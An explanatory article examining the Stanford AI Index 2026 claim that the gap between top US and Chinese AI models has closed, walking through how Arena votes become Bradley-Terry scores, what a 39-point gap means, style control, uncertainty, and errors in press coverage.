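# Arena scores of the top US and Chinese AI models in the Stanford AI Index 2026

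## What did the AI Index 2026 report about US and Chinese models?

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026 by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models had "effectively closed". This was the second of fifteen "top takeaways" at the front of the report, which is the ninth edition of HAI's yearly review of the state of artificial intelligence. The full report is more than 400 pages long, and most people who hear of its findings do so through that list or press coverage of it.

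The models are large language models, which learn from a vast amount of text how to produce text and which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Researchers usually compare them using standardised tests called benchmarks. A typical benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. The second takeaway is instead based on a number from Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the one they prefer.

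### Arena

Arena began as a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley, run by LMSYS, a research collective that had already built a chatbot called Vicuna. LMSYS published the first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) on 3 May 2023, about a week after opening the site under that name. It used votes, in which people read two replies and choose one, because many requests to a chatbot are open-ended and it is very hard to write a program that can judge the quality of the replies.

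That first table ranked nine models on 4,700 votes. Vicuna came first with 1,169 points, and the only Chinese entry, Tsinghua University's ChatGLM-6B, came fifth with 985. The early entrants were mostly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a closed model, which means OpenAI sells access but does not release its parameters. It joined a week later, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), which covered 13 models and about 13,000 votes.

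The project moved to its own website in September 2024, as LMSYS announced in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* that the Berkeley researchers turned it into a company in April 2025, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena. In January 2026 the company shortened its name to Arena and said that more than 5 million people used it each month. By the end of June it reported more than 10 million monthly users and a total of 82 million votes. Arena makes money by selling evaluations, including to developers of the models it ranks.

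A visitor to the site types in any request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. Visitors can also call a tie or rate both answers below standard, as LMArena explained. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, then draws a new pair for the next round. This anonymity is meant to keep voters' opinions of OpenAI or DeepSeek out of the result. Some of the anonymous models are unreleased versions that developers are testing under code names. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes do not count towards the public ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The procedure is essentially the same as in 2023, judging by Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page last updated on 20 November 2026.

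Voters ask their own questions and judge the answers without a marking scheme, so one person may vote for accuracy and another for brevity or a pleasant tone. Arena uses the wins and losses to compute a score for each model, called the Arena score. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Arena keeps separate rankings for images, video, web development and other tasks. The AI Index compares countries using the text leaderboard, the general ranking for written conversation.

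### The chart of the two countries

*Technical Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the second chapter of the report, charts the Arena scores of the best American and the best Chinese model at each date from May 2023, with one line for each country. The models labeled on the American line are OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1-preview, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Those on the Chinese line are ChatGLM-6B, Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat, Zhipu AI's GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview.

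The line for the top US model starts above 1,300, and the line for the top Chinese model starts below 1,000. In March 2026, they end at 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, a gap of 39 points. Stanford HAI also gives the gap as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by the lower score, not a difference in the share of questions answered correctly.

According to a footnote, the scores come from Arena's public historical leaderboard, exported in March 2026 with style control on. Style control estimates how much the length and formatting of answers sway voters and removes that effect from the scores. Checking the 1,503 therefore requires the same setting and the same date. Another chart in the chapter, which Stanford HAI took from the text leaderboard in early 2026, shows a version of Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 1,510. The chapter doesn't explain the seven-point difference, though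 a download on a different day could well account for it.

One advantage of using Arena to compare US and Chinese models is that it collects its own votes and computes its own ratings. For many other benchmarks, the AI Index relies on scores that companies announce for their own models, and Stanford HAI assumes that those scores are accurate.

That other chart also puts the 39-point gap in context. It covers the 15 highest-rated models, which are all within about 46 points of one another. Many of their confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a score is when votes are limited, overlap. ByteDance's model was the only Chinese one in this leading group. Like Anthropic's model, the best models from xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) scored higher than ByteDance's (1,464).

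Stanford HAI describes the narrowing of the gap in stronger terms the further the text is from the chart. Beside the chart, it writes that the American lead "shrank considerably by early 2025" and has stayed narrow since, which is a fair description of two lines that end 39 points apart. In the overview that opens the chapter, it writes that the distance between the countries has closed "almost completely". In the chapter's highlights and the takeaways at the front of the report, the gap has "effectively closed". That last wording is a judgement about how much 39 points matter, and Stanford HAI gives little argument for it in the chapter beyond the chart itself.

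The AI Index 2026 is also inconsistent about whether a Chinese model ever led. Next to the chart, it reports that DeepSeek-R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by five points in February 2025, 1,400 to 1,405. One page later, it says that DeepSeek "briefly matched and surpassed" the top American systems, and in its takeaways, that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. Neither of these last two claims comes with a score that shows a Chinese model ahead.

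In the same chapter, Stanford HAI introduces Arena with the caution that users' preferences may not match correctness and that their prompts may not represent how people use models elsewhere. It recommends treating the ratings as a complement to other evidence, not as an absolute measure of quality. In its discussion of benchmarks, it draws on a 2025 analysis of the platform by Singh and colleagues to add that a high position may partly reflect adaptation to Arena rather than general capability.

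Even with these cautions, the chart supports a narrower finding, that members of the public, voting blind, had come to prefer the best American model's answers to the best Chinese model's only slightly more often than the reverse. The term "performance gap" would also cover coding, mathematics, factual reliability and long autonomous tasks, which votes on chat answers test only indirectly or not at all.

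The caution about adaptation appears in the chapter's list of highlights, directly below "effectively closed", but not in the takeaways. The takeaways also omit the word "Arena", and the second one puts Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% without stating what the percentage measures.

### What the press made of the numbers

Much of the coverage mentioned Arena, but several articles got the figures wrong. One error seems to come from confusing "led with" and "led by". In *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, published in Fortune, Rogelberg (2026) wrote that in May 2023 GPT-4 "led with more than 1,300 Arena points" against fewer than 1,000 for China. This is correct if 1,300 is GPT-4's score. But the next sentence says "that gulf" shrank to 39 points, so a hurried reader could easily take 1,300 for the gulf. Blockport's *China Narrows AI Lead Over U.S. to 39 Arena Points* (2026)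 says GPT-4 "led by more than 1,300 Arena points" while the top Chinese model scored below 1,000, which wrongly makes 1,300 the size of the lead.

GPT-4 cannot have led by 1,300 points in 2023, because the model it was compared with scored just under 1,000. That would put GPT-4 at about 2,300, some 800 points above the best model of March 2026. Stanford HAI gives the score of OpenAI's top model in early 2023 as 1,322, so the lead was a little over 300 points. The mistake makes the American lead in 2023 look about four times as large as it was and exaggerates China's progress since then.

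Another error appears in a summary from the United Nations University (UNU), which put six companies within 25 points of each other: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stanford HAI claimed this only for the first four. Alibaba, at 1,449, was 54 points behind Anthropic, and DeepSeek, at 1,424, was 79 behind. The chapter's highlight is easy to misread, since it follows the 25-point claim with the scores of all six companies and places them in the "top tier". That list and the chapter's chart of companies both omit ByteDance, which had the best Chinese model.

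The most misleading version joined two different measurements together. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the gap had collapsed to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The passage that compares the two countries in the 2026 chapter has no such range. The figures come from the previous year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), and they are American leads on four conventional benchmarks, in percentage points:

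| Benchmark | Subject | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from many academic fields | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Questions that combine text and images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |

The Next Web gives the wrong date for the benchmark gaps, which are from the end of 2023. May 2023 is when the Arena chart begins. The article's range is also wrong because it leaves out the smallest of the four gaps, 13.5 points on MMMU. Mixing the units is more misleading than either error. On a test like MMLU, a gap of one percentage point means one more correct answer per hundred questions, while the 2.7% is a ratio between two ratings calculated from votes. Presenting the two as the start and end of one trend suggests a steep decline that nobody measured. The article repeats the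 confusion later, when it says the United States leads by "less than three percentage points".

The cryptocurrency news site crypto.news was more accurate, giving the year as 2023 and naming the tests as MMLU, MATH and HumanEval. But it credited the figures to the 2026 report and, like The Next Web, left MMMU's 13.5 out of the range. It also presented the 2.7% Arena lead as though it updated the 2023 figures.

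The US lead narrowed on each measure taken separately. On the four benchmarks, it fell to between 0.3 and 8.1 points by the end of 2024. On Arena, it fell from more than 30% in May 2023 to 2.7%, with both gaps calculated as a share of the lower score.

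## How do votes become a score, and what does a 39-point gap mean?

A 39-point gap between two Arena scores means that, if visitors compared the two models many times, the higher-scoring one should get about 55.6% of the votes, counting each tie as half a vote for each model. This prediction is possible even if no one has compared the two directly, because Arena calculates all the scores together from the votes on all the models. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns wins and losses between pairs into one strength number for each competitor.

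### Collecting the votes

Arena calls each comparison a battle. Its software picks the two models, but not purely at random. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. Public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena may show new or leading ones more often. *Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate sampling rule, which favoured the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty in the results. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

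Arena offers voters four options, but its calculation treats a tie the same as a verdict that both answers are bad. Two excellent answers therefore have the same effect on the scores as two useless ones, so a score measures only how a model compares with other models.

Arena discards some votes before it calculates scores. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it limits the number of votes it counts on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also removes conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering (less than 4%) and, since September 2025, votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

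The mix of votes has changed since the AI Index took its data in March 2026. That month Arena began converting 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that these votes have counted towards the rankings since 12 May. The new votes come from longer and harder conversations on average, and none are ties, because Arena ignores a battle when the visitor doesn't choose a model.

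### The Bradley-Terry model

The model is much older than chatbots. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It gives each competitor a positive number, its strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

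A competitor with strength 2 should beat one with strength 1 in two votes out of three, and the same is true for strengths of 20 and 10. Votes can only show the ratios between strengths, so the overall level can be chosen freely.

Bradley-Terry's main advantage is that it needs few numbers. A leaderboard of 300 models has 44,850 possible pairs, each with its own true win rate, and Bradley-Terry describes them all with 299 free numbers. But it assumes that the models fall into one consistent order. If A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of strengths could reproduce the results.

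Arena estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. For any proposed set of strengths, the formula gives a probability for each vote. The computer adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities and looks for the strengths that minimise the total. A vote that had an 80% chance under the proposed strengths adds 0.22 to the total, while one that had a 20% chance adds 1.61, so surprising votes affect the estimates more.

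The last step is to convert the strengths into numbers that look like chess ratings:

score = 1,000 + 400 × log10(strength)

A model ten times as strong as another therefore scores 400 points more. Arena calls this conversion "purely cosmetic" because it doesn't change the predictions. The 400 sets the size of a point. The 1,000 is added to every score to set the level of the scale, and adding any other number instead would fit the votes equally well.

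### An example with three models

Suppose visitors compare three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar. Ash wins 200 of its 300 votes against Birch, and Birch wins 200 of its 300 against Cedar. Odds of 2 to 1 mean that one model is twice as strong as the other, and 400 × log10(2) is about 120, so each model scores about 120 points above the next. Ash is therefore four times as strong as Cedar and should win 80% of votes between the two, even though nobody has compared them.

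Then 100 visitors compare Ash with Cedar, and Ash wins only 70 times. No three strengths can match all three results exactly, so the calculation finds the best fit, which puts Ash 103 points above Birch and Birch 103 points above Cedar. With those scores, Ash should win about 193 votes against Birch and 77 against Cedar, for a total of 270, which is the number it actually won. In the basic model, maximum likelihood always makes each competitor's predicted total of wins equal its actual total.

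Ash's lead over Birch fell from 120 points to 103 because of votes that didn't include Birch. On Arena, too, a model's score can change after votes on other models.

Arena also adjusts for the uneven number of votes, because otherwise the pairs that visitors saw most often would dominate the result. The version that Chiang and colleagues published weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair. If the three pairs in the example count equally, the gap between neighbours shrinks again, to about 91 points.

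| Pair | Votes | Actual win rate | Best fit, every vote equal | Best fit, every pair equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash against Birch | 300 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 62.7% |
| Birch against Cedar | 300 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 62.7% |
| Ash against Cedar | 100 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 73.9% |

If Cedar's score is set at 1,000, Birch's is 1,091 and Ash's is 1,181. Both fits use the same 700 votes, but their estimates of the gap between Ash and Birch differ by 12 points.

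### Why the scores are not Elo ratings

Stanford HAI and many others call the scores "Elo ratings", after the chess rating system. Arena started with Elo in May 2023 but switched to Bradley-Terry that December. Both systems use the same formula to turn a difference in ratings into a chance of winning, but they calculate the ratings differently.

After every game, Elo compares the result with the expected result, multiplies the difference by a constant called K, and moves both ratings by that amount. If K is 10 and the favourite has a 55.6% chance of winning, it gains 4.4 points for a win and loses 5.6 for a defeat. Recent games count for more than old ones, which suits chess because players' skill changes over time.

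LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) gives two reasons for dropping Elo. Arena has the complete record of votes, so it doesn't need to update ratings one game at a time. And most language models stay the same after release, so an old vote is as informative as a new one. Elo ratings had depended noticeably on the order of the votes, so the team had been shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders to get stable numbers. With Bradley-Terry, the order makes no difference. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking* that today's scores are Bradley-Terry estimates rescaled to Elo's range.

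The scores depend on the assumption that models stay the same, so when Arena changed methods, it separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one. The March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version scored 1,152. That 49-point gap is larger than the 39 points between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. LMSYS was unsure whether voters really preferred the older version or whether the people and prompts on the site had changed in the meantime.

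Because Arena fits all the votes at once, it can also recalculate old scores with new votes or methods, so the gap for a past date may change later.

### Converting a gap into votes

For a gap of d points, the higher-scoring model's expected share of the votes is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Gap in points | Expected share of votes | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 1.03 to 1 |
| 39 | 55.6% | 1.25 to 1 |
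| 49 | 57.0% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 278 | 83.2% | 4.95 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

When two models have close scores, every seven points of lead adds about one percentage point to the leader's share of the vote. The five-point American lead in February 2025 therefore meant a nearly even split. With the 39-point lead in March 2026, the American model wins about 56 votes in every 100. That is a real preference, but a person trying both models a few times would probably not notice it. The American lead in May 2023 was a little larger than the 278 points in the table, and with a gap that size the weaker model wins only about one vote in six.

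The basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for ties, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls "a notable portion" of human comparisons. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, as LMSYS described when it introduced the method. So 55.6% is the share of visitors who prefer the better model plus half the share who call a tie.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined a large set of Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties. At that rate, a 39-point gap would mean that 38% of votes favor the higher-scoring model, 27% favor the other and 35% are ties. Excluding ties, the higher-scoring model would win 58.6% of votes.

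More ties also make gaps smaller. Suppose one model wins 60% of the votes that aren't ties. If 20% of all votes are ties, it leads by 56 points. If 40% are ties, it leads by only 42, even though it still wins 60% of the other votes. The gap between two countries' models could therefore shrink partly because visitors ask more questions that both answer equally well. The votes from converted chats, which contain no ties, should widen gaps slightly.

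### Why "2.7%" has no fixed meaning

The AI Index's 2.7% is the 39-point gap divided by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. Dividing by the American model's 1,503 gives 2.6%. The choice of divisor makes little difference, but a more serious problem with the percentage is that the scale has no natural zero.

A percentage makes sense for a quantity like weight, where zero means no weight, but not for Arena scores. An Arena score of zero is the point 1,000 below the level Arena chose as its base, and it doesn't mean that a model has no ability or never wins a vote. If Arena added another 1,000 points to every score, the two models would have 2,503 and 2,464. Every predicted win rate would stay the same, but the gap would be 1.6%. If Arena had never added the first 1,000, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the gap would be 8.4%.

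The AI Index has a smaller version of this problem in its comparison of closed and open-weight models. In March 2026 the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 49 points, 1,503 to 1,454. The AI Index gives this lead as 3.3% in the highlights and 3.4% in the main text. The first figure comes from dividing by the higher score and the second from dividing by the lower one.

The percentages also make large gaps look small. With the best Chinese model at 1,464, any lead under 146 points would be a single-digit percentage, yet a model with a 146-point lead would win about 70% of the votes. Stanford HAI's statement that the gap between the two countries stayed "in the single digits" over the past year therefore doesn't establish that they were nearly equal. The fall from more than 30% in May 2023 to 2.7% has the same weakness. The top American model's expected share of the votes fell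 from about 85% to 55.6%, and those shares don't depend on where Arena put its zero.

### How certain is the gap?

Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score, such as plus or minus 6 points. The code LMArena released for its leaderboards computes 95% intervals. About 95 in 100 such ranges should contain the score that an unlimited number of similar votes would give.

Until July 2025, Arena estimated these ranges by bootstrapping. It drew a new set of votes at random from the real ones, recalculated every score, repeated this many times and measured how much the scores varied. Arena now uses a formula, which it found gave almost the same ranges with much less computing. At the same time, it improved how it weights uncommon battles. This made the ranges wider because each vote on a model with few votes now has more influence.

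A score's margin of error depends mostly on the number of votes. For a model facing opponents of similar strength whose scores are already well known, the margin in points is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, that is about 21 points either way. A margin of 5 points requires about 18,500 votes.

Both scores are uncertain, so the gap between them has its own margin of error, estimated by squaring the two margins, adding them and taking the square root. If one score is accurate to within 6 points and the other to within 8, the gap is accurate to within 10, since 36 plus 64 is 100. With that margin, the American model would still clearly lead, but a 39-point gap could be anything from 29 to 49 points, or 54.2% to 57.0% of the votes.

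This calculation assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. That is only approximately true, because the scores are computed together and share many of the same votes. Anyone with access to the votes could get a more accurate interval by computing it directly for the difference.

Checking only whether two models' intervals overlap is too cautious a way to tell whether their scores differ. With margins of 6 and 8 points, the intervals overlap whenever the gap is smaller than 14, but any gap larger than 10 is distinguishable from zero. Arena's ranks use the overlap method. LMArena explains that each model has a "rank spread", from the best to the worst position it could hold. Its best position is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.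 Two models are tied if their spreads overlap, so a direct test of the gap could separate some of the models that are tied on the leaderboard.

A five-point lead like the one in February 2025 would be distinguishable from zero only if each score had a margin of about 3.5 points or less, which by the rough rule above takes nearly 38,000 votes for each model. DeepSeek had released R1 only on 20 January, so the February lead is better treated as a tie unless the published intervals were unusually narrow.

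All of these margins describe chance variation in the votes. If Arena's visitors differ from other people, or reward something other than quality, more votes will not correct for it.

### Style control

The AI Index used scores with style control on, so the 39-point gap depends on how that adjustment works. Without the adjustment, which Arena introduced in August 2024, a company can raise its model's score by making its answers longer or adding headings, lists and bold text, even if the content is no better.

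LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. Bradley-Terry is a form of logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several factors. In the basic version, the only factors are which two models are competing. Style control adds four more: the differences between the two answers in length, number of headings, number of lists and number of bold passages. The predicted log-odds of a win, the logarithm of the odds, become:

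difference in model strength + effect of each style feature × difference in that feature

The calculation estimates style effects and model strengths together, from the same votes. If longer answers win more often regardless of which model wrote them, it attributes those wins to length and lowers the scores of models that write long answers.

LMSYS used relative differences. For length, it divided the difference between the two answers' word counts by their sum, so 520 words against 500 counts as almost equal (0.02), while 40 against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33). It then put all four features on a common scale so that their effects could be compared. Length had by far the largest effect (0.249), followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019).

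After the adjustment for style, xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top position stayed the same. Both rankings used the same votes, so the adjustment caused all of these changes.

Style control also changes the meaning of a gap. With the setting on, the AI Index's 39-point gap means that the higher-scoring model would be expected to get 55.6% of the votes if the two answers were equally long and similarly formatted. If one model usually writes longer answers than the other, the actual vote will split differently and could be closer or further apart.

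The adjustment can also remove too much. Some answers are longer because they are better, and LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step. The regression doesn't account for why an answer is longer, so it may attribute some of the effect of good reasoning to length. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

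Arena has since used the same approach for other influences on votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) extended it to emojis and emotional tone. When Arena began counting votes from converted chats in May 2026, it found that visitors favoured the answer on the left and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each effect.

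### Does one number per model work?

Every conversion from points to votes assumes that one score can describe a model's strength against every opponent. In the example above, odds of 2 to 1 for Ash over Birch and for Birch over Cedar implied odds of 4 to 1 for Ash over Cedar. This multiplication rule follows from Luce's choice axiom, a 1959 principle that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available.

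Researchers have known since the 1960s that the axiom tends to fail when some of the options are nearly identical. If listeners compare two nearly identical recordings of the same piece of music, they judge them on the few details that differ, and the slightly better one wins quite consistently. When either recording is compared with a different piece, the result depends more on taste. Many language models are near-copies of each other because companies release new versions and several sizes of the same model.

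In November 2026 Bakshi and colleagues tested the assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes, covering 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They labelled each pair by how closely the models were related and estimated a multiplier for how decisive votes between related models were, compared with votes between unrelated ones. A multiplier of 1 would mean the gap in scores predicts votes as well for related models as for unrelated ones.

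| Relation between the models | Multiplier on the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Same company, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A 100-point gap between two versions of a model therefore behaves like a 137-point gap, so the better version wins about 69% of the votes that aren't ties, instead of 64%. For example, Meta's larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that weren't ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

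The multipliers also depend on how ties are treated. Bakshi and colleagues left ties out of the main test, and related models tie more often than unrelated ones. When they counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 pointed in the same direction, but the estimates for each type of relation were very uncertain.

Arena's votes cannot fully test Luce's axiom because voters see only two answers at a time. Bakshi and colleagues therefore asked four language models to choose from three answers, and found that a near-copy took votes mainly from the model it resembled. The effect was much weaker when they compared choices on the same prompt, so part of it may come from related models doing well and badly on the same questions.

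A company deciding whether its new model is better than its old one would do better to compare them directly. In the paper's simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many there were.

The overall ranking hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relations. Scores shifted by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, because about 89% of votes compare unrelated models. The standard conversion worked well for those pairs. Their head-to-head results matched the predictions based on results against other opponents almost exactly, with a multiplier of 0.99.

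Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview come from different companies, so the conversion should be about right for them, though two small corrections could apply. Among the fifth of unrelated pairs with the closest scores, the multiplier was 1.08, which would raise the 55.6% to 56.0%. In the 2025 votes, models with similar wording also had more decisive results, regardless of who made them. If these two models' wording were one standard deviation more alike than average, the figure would be about 56.3%.

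## How did the gap shrink between May 2023 and February 2025?

The American lead fell from about 300 points in May 2023 to about 100 in January 2024, and to between 5 and 23 in February 2025. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, an infographic based on Stanford HAI's data, attributes the catch-up since January 2024 largely to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. But more than half of the total fall had happened by January 2024, a year before DeepSeek released R1. Part of the fall also came from stronger Chinese models joining Arena, where the first Chinese entry had been a small research model.

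The AI Index 2026 charts the whole period but prints few of the intermediate scores. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) has a similar chart that starts in January 2024, when the top American score was 9.26% above the top Chinese one. Voronoi gives that gap as 103 points. Arena (2026) said in a post on X on 14 May 2026 that the gap "three years ago", at the start of the period, was 278 points.

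| Date | Figures from | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI Index 2026 | 1,322 | under 1,000 | over 322 |
| May 2023 | Arena's post | not given | not given | 278 |
| January 2024 | AI Index 2025 | about 1,215 | about 1,112 | 103 |
| February 2025 | AI Index 2025 | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 |
| February 2025 | AI Index 2026 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 |

The two scores for January 2024 are calculated from the gap of 103 points, or 9.26%. The sources' scales are set at different levels, so the drop in the top American score from 1,322 to about 1,215 doesn't mean that American models got worse during 2023, and the gaps are only roughly comparable. The top American model's expected share of the votes fell from at least 83% in May 2023 to 64% in January 2024 and to between 51% and 53% in February 2025.

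### One small Chinese model against GPT-4

On the first leaderboard, the top US model, Vicuna, led the top Chinese model, ChatGLM-6B, by 184 points. A week later, the leaderboard added GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, and the gap grew to about 300 points. This increase came from adding an existing model to the leaderboard rather than from technical progress.

ChatGLM-6B was an open-weight model released by Tsinghua University in March 2023. It had about six billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Models with more parameters tend to be more capable and cost more to run. OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4, but its predecessor GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

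In May 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of every small open-weight model, whatever its country. Stanford HAI puts GPT-4's lead over Vicuna, the best of them, at 174 points, about half its lead over ChatGLM-6B. ChatGLM-6B trailed Vicuna by a similar margin, with roughly half of Vicuna's 13 billion parameters.

China already had larger chatbots, but neither Baidu's Ernie Bot, launched in March 2023, nor Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, launched in April, was on the first leaderboard. In July, LMSYS (2023) named some of the new models it was evaluating, including Meta's Llama 2, Anthropic's Claude 2 and ChatGLM2-6B, a successor to ChatGLM-6B of similar size. In LMArena's changelog, which starts in July 2025, the first Ernie model to join the text leaderboard appears in November 2025.

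The AI Index's chart starts by comparing the best American commercial model with a small Chinese research model. GPT-4's lead over the best Chinese chatbot in May 2023 is unknown, because Arena's visitors could not compare the two.

### From Qwen-14B-Chat to DeepSeek-V3

The next Chinese model labelled on the chart is Qwen-14B-Chat, which Alibaba released with open weights in September 2023. It had 14 billion parameters, more than twice as many as ChatGLM-6B. The one after that is GLM-4-0520, a version of the GLM-4 model that Zhipu AI had launched in January 2024. The number in its name suggests a date of 20 May. It was a closed model like GPT-4, so by mid-2024 the chart was comparing two companies' commercial models. The later gaps therefore measure the distance between the countries better than the May 2023 gap does.

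OpenAI's models led for much of this time. Among closed models, the AI Index labels GPT-4-0125-preview, from January 2024, and then o1-preview, from September that year, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.

A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, makes it possible to compare models from different months on one scale. The newest model in it dates from 26 March 2025, so the copy is probably from around the start of April. These are ordinary scores, without style control:

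| Model | Company | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125-preview | OpenAI | January 2024 | 1,245 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | August 2024 | 1,274 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 1,335 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 1,351 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 1,318 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 1,359 |

OpenAI improved by 106 points in eleven months between GPT-4-0125-preview and its best reasoning model. The Chinese models improved faster, by 85 points in about five months between GLM-4-Plus and R1. Even before R1, China was no longer far behind. In the 2025 AI Index's top ten for January 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was seventh and Step-2-16K-Exp, from the Shanghai company StepFun, was ninth.

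The number of Chinese entrants also grew, from one university model on the first leaderboard to at least 20 models in the copy from spring 2025, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, StepFun, Tencent and 01.AI. With more entrants, the best of them is likely to score higher even if the typical Chinese model is no better, so the top score alone overstates how much the average model improved.

### Did DeepSeek-R1 take first place?

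DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Like o1, it reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* gives its size as 671 billion parameters, more than 100 times that of ChatGLM-6B, though only 37 billion are active at any one time. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

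DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, so the 41-point difference between them in the table comes from the training that followed. DeepSeek trained R1 in four further stages to improve its step-by-step reasoning, and released it less than four weeks after V3.

It is harder to say whether R1 ever put China in first place. The AI Index 2026 uses both "briefly matched" and "surpassed", and also describes the two countries as trading the lead several times, but its scores put R1 five points behind o1.

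According to China Daily's *China's DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT in US app downloads* (2025), R1 ranked third overall in Arena on Friday 24 January, the week of its release, and tied with o1 for first place when style control was on. The article gives R1's score as 1,357 and o1's as 1,352.

In the copy from spring 2025, the two models' ordinary scores were 1,359 and 1,351, almost the same as in the China Daily article. The article's scores, which appear to show a five-point Chinese lead with style control on, therefore probably come from the ordinary ranking. If so, R1 was ahead of o1 but only third in that ranking, and the article doesn't show which of the two scored higher with style control.

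The same copy shows how much the setting matters. It gives each model's rank both ways:

| Model | Version date | Ordinary score | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 21 January | 1,380 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (Google) | 5 February | 1,380 | 6 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest (OpenAI) | 29 January | 1,375 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January | 1,359 | 9 | 7 |
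| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December | 1,351 | 10 | 6 |

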